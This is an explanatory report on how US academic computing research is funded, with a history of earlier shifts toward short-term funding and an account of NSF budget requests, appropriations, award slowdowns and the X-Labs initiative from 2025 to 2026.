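# Public Funding Cuts in Academic Computing Research and the Turn to Industry Agendas

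## Who pays for computing research at universities, and how does the money reach a lab?

Academic computing research is the work that professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do at universities on algorithms, software, networks, security, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the federal government has paid for most of it for decades, but since 2025 the administration has sought deep cuts in this funding. Companies already do much of the leading AI research in their own laboratories. Whether academics will now take more of their research questions from companies, and whether that would harm research, depends partly on who funds the research and what each funder pays for.

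US universities spent $3.96 billion on computing research in fiscal year (FY) 2024, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the National Science Foundation's statistical office. Federal agencies supplied about two-thirds of the money, the universities themselves about a fifth, and companies under 5 percent.

### The funders

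The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the government agency that funds basic research outside medicine. Basic research aims to gain knowledge, with no particular product in mind. NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) had $932.7 million in FY2025, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Of this, $744 million was for research, $136 million for infrastructure such as shared computing systems, and $52 million for education. Professors propose their own research questions to CISE, which chooses among them with the help of outside reviewers.

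The Department of Defense funds more university computing research than NSF does. In FY2024, universities spent $1.15 billion of defence money on it and $910 million from NSF, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. The largest defence source is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, where a programme manager picks a problem, invites teams to work on it and checks their progress against milestones. The Navy, Army and Air Force also run their own research offices.

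Defence agencies also fund a different kind of work from NSF. DARPA committed about $343 million to computing at universities in FY2024. It classed $31 million of that as basic research, $138 million as applied research, which aims at a practical use, and $174 million as experimental development, the building and testing of new products and systems. NSF classed 83 percent of its computing money as basic research. These figures come from NCSES's *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions* and its companion tables on research as a whole and on experimental development.

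Other agencies contribute less. In FY2024, the Department of Health and Human Services funded $214 million of university computing research, and the Department of Energy, which runs several of the world's largest supercomputers, funded $77 million.

The universities' own contribution, $857 million, depends partly on federal grants. Across all fields, universities spent $30.2 billion of their own money on research that year. By NCSES's breakdown, about 30 percent of it covered either their agreed share of the cost of outside grants or overhead that outside funders did not cover, costs that would not exist without those grants. Companies spent $188 million on university computing research, and nonprofit organisations, including private foundations such as Sloan and Simons, spent $110 million.

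### What a grant buys, and how a lab wins one

The median CISE research grant in FY2019 was $166,559 a year for three years, or about half a million dollars in total, according to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*. Most of the money pays people. The main costs are a doctoral student's stipend and tuition, a month or so of summer salary for the professor (US universities commonly pay professors for nine months), travel, and equipment or computing time. The university also adds a percentage for buildings, libraries and administration, called overhead or indirect costs, at a rate it negotiates with the government.

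In round numbers, if tuition is $25,000, a student's stipend and benefits are $45,000, the professor's summer month is $22,000, and overhead is 55 percent of everything except tuition, the median grant leaves about $24,000 a year for travel, machines and undergraduate help. About $50,000 goes to the university as overhead. Under a flat 15 percent rate, overhead on the same work would be about $14,000. Congress rejected such a cap in 2025, and the administration has tried again for health research, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

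A typical grant supports roughly one doctoral student. The directorate's totals are consistent with this. Kurose (2018), then its head, reported that its $936 million budget for FY2017 supported 6,539 graduate students and 7,230 senior researchers.

To get funding, a professor writes a proposal to one of CISE's programmes. The main competition, Future CoRe, covers eleven of them, from algorithms to human-centred computing, and offers $280 million for about 600 awards, according to NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*. A programme officer sends the proposal out for peer review, in which other researchers in the field rate it in writing or meet as a panel. The officer then recommends whether to fund it. Across all fields in FY2025, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals with 197,242 reviews, about four and a half each, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request* page. That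 average may fall, because NSF (2026) told computing researchers in January that programme officers now have more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs.

The funding rate is the share of proposals that end in an award. It was 19 percent for NSF as a whole in FY2025 and 21 percent for CISE research grants in FY2019. The rate can drop because the agency makes fewer awards or because more people apply, so it is not by itself a measure of the budget. A low rate also means that more effort goes into unfunded proposals. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work (R&D World, 2026). At about 43,000 proposals and 8,300 awards a year, that is more than 600 hours for every funded project.

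### Contracts, gifts and cloud credits

With a government grant, the researcher proposes the question within a programme whose subject the agency has chosen. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the university can keep ownership of inventions and the government gets a free licence to use them. The team normally publishes whatever it finds. DARPA's agreements often give the agency much more say over the problem and the timetable. NSF is moving some way in that direction. It plans to fund a new programme called X-Labs through "other transactions", which are agreements outside the standard rules for grants, according to Eos (2026).

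A company contract, usually called a sponsored research agreement, starts with a statement of work that the company and the professor negotiate. Commonly, the company pays overhead, may read a paper before publication to protect confidential material or file a patent, and gets an option to license what the lab invents. Some companies insist on owning the inventions. In the NSF-sponsored Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, member companies and academics agree on shared problems, and more than 2,000 students a year work on them. About 30 percent of those students take jobs with a member company when they finish.

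A gift has no deliverables and normally gives the company no claim on the results. The professor decides how to use it, often within a theme the company has announced, and the university usually charges little or no overhead. But the company decides who receives a gift and whether to give another, so a professor who hopes for a second one has a reason to keep the donor interested. Cloud credits are computing time usable only on the donor's platform. The researcher generally chooses the question and keeps the result, but the credits expire and cannot be used to pay a student.

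### From the president's request to a student's pay

Federal money reaches a lab in stages, each with its own published figure. The first is the president's request, which is only a proposal. For FY2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, including $346 million for CISE, but Congress approved $8.75 billion for NSF. Requests have predicted funding poorly. Between FY2008 and FY2026, Congress gave NSF less than the president requested in most years, but more in all five years when Donald Trump's administration proposed a cut.

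An appropriation is the sum Congress votes. Congress generally sets it for a whole account, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) explains. CISE is only part of NSF's research account, which NSF later divides among its directorates within any limits Congress attaches. For FY2026, Congress directed that no directorate should lose more than 5 percent compared with FY2024. The figure for CISE therefore depends on a decision by NSF and appears later than the figure for the whole agency.

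When NSF signs a grant, it creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. It can obligate research money during the fiscal year for which Congress appropriated it and the year after, but it usually carries little over: about 2 percent of the research account into FY2025 and under 1 percent into FY2026. Congress can also appropriate money that NSF never gets to obligate. In FY2025 Congress designated $234 million for NSF's construction account as emergency money, and the president cancelled it on the ground that there was no emergency.

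Expenditure is the last stage. The university pays the student month by month, so a three-year grant signed in September 2026 still covers wages in 2029. Figures for this stage come from the HERD survey, a yearly census of university research spending, and are published with a long delay. The FY2024 survey covered July 2023 to June 2024 at most universities, and NCSES (2025) released the results on 23 December 2025. On that timetable, spending between July 2025 and June 2026 will appear around the end of 2027.

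Federal obligations and university research spending can move in opposite directions in the same year. NCSES found in its survey of federal agencies that their obligations to universities for science and engineering fell 4.3 percent in FY2024. University research spending rose 8.1 percent that year, and spending on computing research rose 9.4 percent. Labs were still spending grants from earlier years. When an agency cancels a grant, the lab has to stop spending almost at once, but the obligation was counted in an earlier year's total.

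The way an agency pays a grant also affects how many new grants it can award each year. NSF can commit the whole sum at the start, in a standard grant, or commit one year at a time and add instalments if money is available, in a continuing grant. Standard grants protect labs from later cuts, but switching to them quickly on a fixed budget leaves money for fewer new grants that year.

Suppose an agency has $600 million a year and makes three-year grants of $600,000. If it pays in yearly instalments, it starts 1,000 grants a year and spends $400 million on the 2,000 already running. If it switches to paying new grants in full upfront, it still owes the instalments on the old ones, so it can afford only 333 new grants in the first year and 667 in the second before returning to 1,000 in the third. Over those first two years it starts 1,000 fewer projects, even though its annual budget stays the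 same.

The White House budget office pressed agencies to pay more grants in full up front in 2025 and 2026, and Congress limited the practice, according to FABBS. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal grants, accepts that full payment can be prudent but argues that the rapid switch cuts the number of awards while spending looks unchanged, and that this was probably the intent. The effect follows from the arithmetic, and NSF's FY2025 totals are consistent with it. NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly the same as the year before, but made fewer new grants, according to Briefly's (2025) summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*. The intent is harder to establish.

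### What the "80 percent" measures

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, often defends this system by citing CISE's share of research funding. CRA's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*, a protest against staff dismissals, states that CISE supports "nearly 80 percent of fundamental computing research at U.S. universities". That share is hard to reconcile with CISE's budget of under $1 billion a year, because universities spend $2.6 billion of federal money alone on computing research.

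A year earlier, CRA's *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024) gave a fuller version of the claim, putting NSF's share of federal support for basic computer science research at academic institutions at 78 percent. The claim holds on that definition. Federal agencies committed $894 million to basic computing research at universities in FY2024, and $722 million of it, or 81 percent, came from NSF. NSF's share is smaller under broader definitions of the research.

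| Federal money for computing at universities, FY2024 | Total | NSF | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, basic research | $894 million | 81% | 11% |
| Obligations, basic and applied research | $1,437 million | 60% | 20% |
| Obligations, including experimental development | $1,724 million | 50% | 33% |
| Expenditure, all research and development | $2,597 million | 35% | 44% |

The last row comes from a different survey. Federal agencies report obligations, while universities report expenditure, and they classify the work differently. The National Institutes of Health reported no computing research at universities, while universities reported $214 million of computing research paid for by its parent department. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from defence projects on which universities are subcontractors. The university reports the federal money it spends, while the agency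 records a commitment to the main contractor. When non-federal sources are included, NSF paid for 23 percent of university computing research in FY2024.

It is also a mistake to credit the share to CISE, since the NCSES figures do not separate NSF's directorates and other parts of NSF also fund computing. NSF has done this in its own budget requests, which give CISE's share as 89 percent for FY2016, 82 percent for FY2017 and 87 percent for FY2021. The two measures already differed in FY2016, when Defense paid for 41.9 percent of federally funded university computing by expenditure and NSF for 40.9 percent, according to the National Science Board's *Federal funding of academic S&E R&D, by agency and field* (2018).

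The narrower definition still matters for some purposes. Most of what the Defense Department buys from university computing labs is applied research or development, so its larger total could not easily replace NSF's money if that fell. A deep cut to CISE would leave much of the field's federal income in place but remove a large part of the money for questions that researchers choose themselves.

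## Has public funding for computing turned short-term before?

Governments have pushed university computing research towards shorter-term or more practical goals at least three times: in the United States around 1970, in Britain from 1973, and in US defence research after 2001. NSF has since changed more slowly, as its budget has stayed flat while more people have competed for it.

### The Mansfield Amendment

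In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, gave a few university groups large computing grants with loosely specified goals. The results included time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield added a provision to the FY1970 military procurement act that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to "a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to fund basic research.

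A year later, Congress softened the rule to allow research that had a potential military use in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. By then the military departments had reviewed all their research projects and stressed the need to spell out each one's relevance, according to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*. Professors still did not have to name a military purpose in their proposals. Officials commonly screened projects using separate summaries on file at the Pentagon, so some work continued with a scientific description on campus and a military one in Washington.

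The shift in funding priorities outlasted the amendment. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history sympathetic to ARPA's early computing office, traces a move from basic research to applications. After J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who had founded the office, left it for the second time in 1975, the office turned from interactive computing back to military command and control, and universities received a smaller share of the budget. It is uncertain how much of this the amendment caused, since its strict wording covered only one year's funding and George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, independently wanted practical results.

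Mansfield got part of the transfer to civilian agencies that he wanted. NSF's appropriation rose from $400 million in FY1969 to $622 million in FY1972, a 34 percent increase after inflation, based on Congressional Research Service figures. But that money covered every science, and NSF's grants were smaller than those that had built ARPA's computing centres.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, then the main public funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. His 1973 report divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and an attempt to bridge the two by building general-purpose robots. Lighthill thought automation was worthwhile if it stayed close to industry, and brain modelling if it stayed close to biology. He judged the attempt to bridge them a failure, mainly because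 programs that solved small puzzles broke down on realistic problems, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively.

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that Lighthill's scheme left out AI's main subject, the study of problem-solving for its own sake, whether or not it helped industry or explained the brain. The historian Jon Agar has since argued that Lighthill reached his verdict because he had always believed the best research is tied to practical problems, and that the council steered the inquiry from the start.

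British AI shrank to a few universities, chiefly Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The report was not the only cause, since personal quarrels had already divided the Edinburgh group, the country's largest. Large-scale public money returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers. The government put in about £200 million and companies about £150 million, and most projects brought universities and firms together. Lighthill had been right that the methods of the day were weak, but the cuts removed much of the small community that might have worked on better ones, and Britain took ten years to start rebuilding it.

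### DARPA after 2001

The DARPA episode is much better documented, because Congress made the agency produce figures. Anthony Tether became director in 2001, and computing researchers soon complained that DARPA was withdrawing from universities. According to *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005), they had only anecdotes until the Senate Armed Services Committee asked DARPA about this in 2005. DARPA does not budget by discipline, so its staff went through more than 400 projects to decide which counted as computer science. The agency's answers are in the record of a House Committee on Science hearing that May, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

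| DARPA money for computer science | FY2001 | FY2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all recipients | $546 million | $583 million |
| To universities | $214 million | $123 million |
| of which high-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million |
| of which intelligent software | about $28 million | about $8 million |
| of which information security | $20 million | $4 million |
| of which "asymmetric threats" (counter-terrorism) | $11–12 million | programme ended |

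The university share of the budget fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the budget itself grew slightly. University funding fell by $91 million overall, but by about $100 million in the four programmes, so it must have grown slightly in the rest of the portfolio. Over half the fall came from high-performance computing, where DARPA had moved from studying designs to building a machine with companies such as IBM, Cray and Sun. The figures leave out work that universities did as subcontractors.

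DARPA also began holding "go/no-go" reviews every 12 to 18 months, at which projects had to show results or lose their funding. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a professor on such a contract could not safely promise to fund a student until graduation. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of academics and executives, reported in *Cyber Security: A Crisis of Prioritization* (2005) that DARPA had once spent much of its budget on unclassified work with a time horizon beyond five years, but that by FY2004 "very little, if any" of the agency's security research was fundamental.

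Computer scientists Edward Lazowska of Washington and David Patterson of Berkeley made the broader case that May in *An Endless Frontier Postponed*, an editorial in *Science*. They blamed the short reviews, growing secrecy and limits on foreign students, and warned that NSF was now funding long-term research almost alone. NSF supplied 86 percent of federal money for fundamental computing research at universities. Lazowska co-chaired the president's panel and Patterson sat on it, so the two documents are not independent and largely make the same case. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar view of microchip research that February, finding that DARPA's withdrawal had "created a vacuum".

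Tether denied that DARPA had decided to move away from basic research. He told the House Committee on Science that the agency's job since 1958 had been to find promising ideas and develop them until they could be used, so money naturally moved from universities to industry as a project matured. DARPA's basic research budget for all fields had tripled, from $55 million in FY1999 to $170 million in FY2005, and the universities' share of it had risen. He argued that computer science had lost ground to projects that combined several disciplines, and he cited ongoing speculative work, including an artificial arm controlled by thought. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, added that computing had grown far beyond the field DARPA first supported, and that a wider set of funders was now appropriate.

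Tether also challenged the critics, saying in CRA's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005), "I never get an answer to the question of what we're not doing." The challenge was fair, because past successes do not entitle a field to a fixed budget. Patterson gave one answer in IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. Chipmakers were switching to processors with several cores, each able to run its own instructions, and nobody knew how to write ordinary software for them.

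Regina Dugan, who succeeded Tether in 2009, largely settled the factual dispute in the critics' favour. After looking into what she called the breach with universities, Dugan (2010) told Congress that DARPA's funding of US research universities, in all fields, had fallen by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008. Yearly go/no-go decisions had made it hard for professors to take on graduate students. Universities working as subcontractors to defence companies had also come under the companies' restrictions on foreign nationals and on publishing. This undercuts Tether's assurance that university funding as a whole was holding steady, although his data stopped at 2004. Dugan also described the focus on nearer-term problems as "noble" and a response to two wars, and said the harm to universities was perhaps unintended.

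Reversing the shift to short-term funding took years. In 2005 the Senate committee asked the Pentagon to review its strategy for computing research, and in 2007 the president's science advisers urged a return to larger and longer projects. Dugan toured campuses in 2009, and Lazowska (2010), in *More re DARPA*, called her testimony "impressive and heartening".

Much of the demand had meanwhile shifted to NSF. Proposals to CISE, its computing directorate, rose from about 2,000 in 1999 to 6,500 in 2004, and the share funded fell to 16 percent. Peter Freeman, who ran the directorate, attributed part of the rise to the Pentagon's retreat. The House committee's staff thought it was hard to tell how much, because the 24 leading departments had also increased their faculty by 27 percent in four years and scientists from other fields had started applying. The change of funder also mattered because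 DARPA's programme managers could back an unusual idea on their own judgement, while NSF used peer review, which the committee's staff noted draws on more opinions but tends to be more conservative.

### The "tire tracks" charts

The president's panel supported its case with a chart from *Innovation in Information Technology*, a 2003 National Academies study. Researchers call it the "tire tracks" diagram because its parallel bands look like tire marks. It covers 19 kinds of computing business that grew to at least $1 billion a year. For each, separate lines mark the years of university research, industrial research, and product sales, and arrows show where people or ideas moved between them.

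Relational databases, which store information in linked tables and are now used in most banking and booking systems, are a good example. The chart lists Berkeley and Wisconsin for the university research, IBM for the industrial research, and Oracle, IBM and Sybase for the products. Edgar Codd of IBM published the idea in 1970. In 1973 Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley began building a working system, Ingres, with money from NSF and the armed services, and IBM started its own prototype soon after. Oracle, a new company working from IBM's published papers, sold a product in 1979, and IBM followed in 1981. Sales passed $1 billion a year by about 1990, some 20 years after Codd's paper. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a CRA body that promotes long-range research, Lazowska has told Congress that such research often takes 15 years or more to pay off.

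The database story also shows how little the chart can establish about public money. A company came up with the founding idea and was building its own system while Berkeley built Ingres. Public money paid to train people who later started database firms and to spread a free working version, which probably sped up the industry's development. We can only guess whether the industry would have arrived much later without it. Lazowska (2004), in *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*, described the chart as showing only "a subset of the contributors" and warned against reading it as a pipeline from campus to company.

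Selection is a more serious problem. The chart includes only fields that became billion-dollar businesses, so it would look the same whether the 19 successes grew out of 200 funded projects or 20,000. It cannot show how often long-term grants succeed, or that short-term grants do worse. That would take a record of what became of every project an agency funded in, say, 1975, including those that led nowhere. Even with such a record, success would be hard to judge. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an earlier history of federal support, notes that benefits may stay hidden until another technology catches up, as they did for computer graphics until suitable hardware became widely available, and that projects that miss their goals can still guide later work.

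The chart does suggest that if payoffs take 15 years or more, nobody can judge a cut by the state of the industry soon afterwards. Lazowska and Patterson expected that, if the trends of 2005 continued, the winners of computing's highest prize in 2035 would probably not be in the United States.

### Twenty flat years at NSF

NSF never had a director like DARPA's Tony Tether. Its appropriation rose from $5.59 billion in FY2006 to $8.75 billion in FY2026. In 2023 dollars, using the price index in the Congressional Research Service's table, it rose only half a percent, from $8.13 billion to about $8.17 billion. Excluding a one-time $3 billion in stimulus money in FY2009, the inflation-adjusted budget peaked at $9.50 billion in FY2020 and has since fallen 14 percent.

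Widder (2026) makes the same comparison in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*. He has spent a career arguing for the agency's funding, but his arithmetic is correct. He adds that Congress has repeatedly passed laws promising to double NSF's budget but has never appropriated the money. For FY2026 it had authorised $17.8 billion, about twice what it provided. The index tracks prices across the whole economy, while a research grant mostly pays for people, so the adjusted figures overstate what a grant buys wherever stipends and tuition have risen faster than general inflation.

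NSF's computing budget did no better than its budget as a whole. In FY2006, CISE and the separate office that then ran NSF's supercomputing had a combined budget of about $620 million, or roughly $900 million in 2023 dollars. CISE later took over that office's work, and its FY2025 budget was about $890 million in 2023 dollars.

The surge in proposals and the hiring of the early 2000s came before this flat period, and departments kept hiring in the 2010s as many more undergraduates enrolled in computing. If a budget buys the same amount each year while the number of professors applying grows by half, the average professor gets a third less. CISE's funding rate still recovered from 16 percent in FY2004 to 21 percent in FY2019. Across all fields, NSF handled about 42,000 proposals in FY2006 and funded a quarter of them. In FY2025 it handled slightly more and funded 19 percent, or about 2,000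 fewer projects, partly because it had begun paying more grants in full at the start.

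## What has been cut in the United States since 2025?

Congress has cut NSF's budget by about 3 percent since FY2024, although the administration has twice asked for a cut of more than half. Over the same period, the number of new grants has fallen by well over a third because NSF has changed how it pays for grants and has left much of its money uncommitted. Computing has lost less than most other sciences so far.

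| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's request for NSF | $11.35 billion | $10.18 billion | $3.90 billion | $3.96 billion |
| Appropriation available to NSF | $9.06 billion | $8.83 billion | $8.75 billion | undecided |
| CISE's budget | $989 million | $933 million | $840–940 million (estimate) | $346 million requested |
| New NSF awards by mid-September | over 10,000 | 8,600 | 6,200 | – |

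### What the administration requested

NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* proposed cutting CISE by 65 percent, from $989 million in FY2024 to $346 million. Engineering would have lost 75 percent and the mathematical and physical sciences 67 percent. In April 2026 the administration requested the same $346 million for CISE in FY2027. Most of that cut would fall on research. Spending on shared computing systems and other infrastructure would drop by 29 percent, and the rest of CISE's budget by 69 percent, from $797 million to $250 million.

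NSF estimates that under its FY2027 budget request it would make 2,100 research grants across all fields, compared with 5,800 in its FY2025 plan, and that the funding rate for research proposals would fall from 18 to 7 percent. The agency would also cut funding for graduate fellowships from $433 million to $247 million and look for companies to share the cost, with fellows doing "sponsored research apprenticeships" in return.

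The FY2026 and FY2027 budget requests both presented AI as a priority and included $655 million for it across NSF's directorates. In the FY2026 request, that was 3 percent more than NSF had spent on AI in FY2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the FY2027 request, it was a 32 percent cut, because NSF had raised its AI spending to $965 million in FY2025. The agency's total budget did not grow that year, so the increase must have come from other subjects or from counting more grants as AI.

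### What Congress appropriated

For FY2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and its Senate counterpart proposed $9.0 billion. Congress settled on $8.75 billion. It kept the main research account at $7,176.5 million, the same as in the two previous years. The savings came from the education account, which fell from $1,172 million to $938 million, and from the account for NSF's staff and running costs, which fell from $448 million to $355 million, the amount the administration had requested.

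FY2027 began on 1 October 2026, but at the start of December Congress had not agreed on the year's appropriation. Agencies are operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds them until 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described both the funding levels and the conditions attached to them as unsettled in November.

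The House and Senate are again far apart on NSF funding. On 13 May the House committee approved $7 billion for NSF by 32 votes to 28 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). On 12 November the Senate committee published a draft with a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee promises to support AI and quantum research as well as NSF's core research.

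The House's FY2027 spending bill would cut NSF's research account by $736 million, according to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*. But the bill would also move NSF's education programmes into that account, and FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* warns that this masks a larger cut. Research and education together received $8.11 billion in FY2026, so the House's $6.44 billion for both would be a cut of $1.67 billion, or 21 percent.

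### Cancelled grants, lost staff and a dismissed board

In 2025 NSF cancelled grants it had already made, which drew more press attention than anything else the agency did that year. Few of them were in computing. Peter Brass, who used to run NSF's programme in theoretical computer science, estimated that the cancellations had affected about 2 percent of awards and that NSF had since restored perhaps a third of those. He also wrote that the effect was very small outside the education and social science directorates (Brass, 2026, *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director*). He had left the agency when he wrote the post and gave no data, so the 2 percent is an informed guess.

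The cuts were much deeper at some universities. NSF cancelled about three-quarters of Harvard's research grants, but a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the cancellations were illegal. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that the agency's grants office put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold in April 2026. Proposals from the four universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91 days in that office, compared with the usual ten. NSF removed the note of the hold from its records for Duke, Harvard and Yale on 28 May. About 85 percent of the 33 stalled proposals were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, so at most about five were in computing.

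Staff losses at NSF affect every applicant. Brass wrote in April 2026 that the agency had hired nobody since the administration took office. Many of its programme officers used to be "rotators", researchers on loan from universities for a few years, and NSF was no longer replacing them when they left. The remaining officers were running programmes in fields where they knew few researchers, which makes it harder to pick suitable reviewers.

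NSF has also abolished the 37 divisions, mostly organised by discipline, that made up its six long-standing research directorates, and replaced them with sections. In April 2026 the administration dismissed the whole National Science Board, which sets the agency's policy and approves major funding decisions. Board members needed Senate confirmation until Congress dropped that requirement in 2012, and Widder argues that the change left the board exposed.

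### Fewer awards

According to Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, NSF had made 6,200 awards by 17 September 2026, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, compared with 8,600 by the same point in FY2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, understood from contacts at the agency that it had effectively finished making awards for the year. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Nature*, reported that every directorate was making fewer awards and projected about 6,100 for the full year, which would be 46 percent below the 2021 to 2024 average and the lowest number since the early 1980s.

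The number of NSF awards fell in both years, but for different reasons. In FY2025 NSF committed about as much money as before but made fewer awards with it. In FY2026 it committed less money. Quinn reports that it had committed $6.3 billion by mid-September, against $8.1 billion a year earlier. If it had committed the full $8.1 billion at the FY2026 ratio of awards to dollars, it would have made about 8,000 awards. On that rough calculation, the drop in committed money explains around three-quarters of the fall from 8,600 awards to 6,200.

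A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 held up funding, and Garisto reports that the White House then delayed releasing NSF's budget. Some units did not learn how much they could spend until mid-June, five months after Congress had passed the appropriation.

Brass offers another explanation for the slowdown in awards in late 2025, but it is wrong. He wrote that continuing resolutions are based on the president's budget request, so a 60 percent cut was in force for the first half of FY2025. He probably meant FY2026, since the Biden administration made the FY2025 request, which was for more money than Congress provided. If he were right, a president could cut an agency's funding just by proposing a cut, for as long as Congress failed to pass a budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resolution signed in November 2025 funded NSF at the previous year's level, as did the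 law covering all of FY2025, so the law did not require the slowdown.

NSF can still commit this money in FY2027, so it may make up part of the shortfall then. But it would be carrying over far more than usual, and Neal Lane, who directed NSF under President Clinton, told *Nature* that holding back so much in one year was unprecedented.

### Paying for grants in full at the start

NSF staff told *Nature* that in most cases they can no longer pay multi-year grants in yearly instalments. The agency has also been paying the remaining instalments on older grants all at once. Switching to full payment reduces the number of new awards at first, and the reduction is larger when grants last longer.

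A programme with $100 million a year that makes five-year grants of $1 million can start 100 grants a year if it pays them in yearly instalments of $200,000. It spends $20 million on those and $80 million on the 400 grants from the previous four years. If it switches to paying new grants in full upfront, it still owes the $80 million in the first year, so it can start only 20 new grants with the remaining $20 million. Each year after that, it owes $20 million less on the old grants.

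| | Owed on old grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $80 million | 100 | 500 |
| Year 1 | $80 million | 20 | 420 |
| Year 2 | $60 million | 40 | 360 |
| Year 3 | $40 million | 60 | 320 |
| Year 4 | $20 million | 80 | 300 |
| Year 5 | none | 100 | 300 |

Over the first four years the programme starts 200 grants instead of 400. New awards return to normal in the fifth year, but the number of running grants is then still 40 percent below its old level and does not recover fully until the ninth year. The programme commits $100 million every year, but universities have not yet spent some of the money they have been promised.

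Paying off old grants early further reduces the number of new grants in the first years. Every $1 million the programme pays ahead of schedule means one fewer new grant that year and one more later. The effect at NSF should be milder than in the example, because its grants last three years on average and it already paid some of them in full. People who apply during the transition are less likely to get a grant.

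### The June 2026 cuts and X-Labs

In June 2026 the journal *Science* obtained an internal memo showing how NSF was dividing its FY2026 money. Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, reported that the agency was cutting hundreds of its basic science programmes by 20 to 30 percent or more, although its overall budget was down only 3 percent. The memo, dated 18 June, came from a unit in the mathematical and physical sciences that had lost 30 percent of its budget of about $260 million. According to van Deelen (2026), the memo instructed staff to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the researchers.

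People inside and outside NSF told *Science* they suspected the agency was freeing money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative it had announced in May. NSF declined to comment. X-Labs will pay independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs to turn discoveries into new technology. NSF plans to give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years, with payments tied to milestones. At the maximum of $50 million a year, one team would cost as much as 300 median CISE grants. Congress had not put money for X-Labs in the FY2026 budget.

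The agency's spending plan for the year partly supports the suspicion. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared it with FY2024, when the research account was the same size to the dollar. The six older research directorates, including computing, together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Each lost more than the 5 percent Congress had allowed. The budget of Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), the directorate that runs X-Labs, rose from $618 million to $901 million.

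TIP gained $283 million, which is close to the $250 million a year that X-Labs would cost ($1.5 billion over six years). But that is only a third of what the older directorates lost, and most of the rest went to cross-agency programmes, administrative support and polar research. An NSF employee gave *Nature* another account in August, saying that the agency had put about $1 billion into a central fund that its ordinary programmes could not use. Most of that money was for a programme called Major Research Challenges, which covers subjects such as advanced materials and AI. X-Labs may therefore explain some of the cuts, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

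Much of TIP's growth restores what it lost in FY2024, when it took the largest cut of any directorate, down from about $880 million the year before. This weakens Widder's claim that TIP grew by taking money from the older directorates. His point about who receives the money is stronger. About 80 percent of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, while 41 percent of TIP's FY2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law requires.

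### What CISE lost

The computing directorate did better than most in this reallocation. Widder puts the loss since FY2024 at 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 percent for biology, 22 percent for the geosciences and 17 percent for engineering. Based on the directorates' FY2024 budgets, those cuts total about $650 million of the $860 million. The remaining loss of roughly $210 million falls on computing and the mathematical and physical sciences together, and is about 8 percent of their combined budgets.

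Both fell by more than 5 percent, so computing must have been cut by between 5 and roughly 15 percent from its FY2024 level, leaving CISE with about $840 million to $940 million in FY2026. CISE's FY2025 budget of $933 million was already 5.7 percent below FY2024, just under the floor that Congress later set. Any further cut in FY2026 may therefore have been small, or it could have been as large as $90 million.

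A budget plan allows spending but doesn't guarantee it. A programme that receives its money in June has little time to choose projects and process grants before the fiscal year ends on 30 September, and staff had to submit all their recommendations by 3 August. CISE may have ended FY2026 with a nearly intact budget but many fewer new grants.

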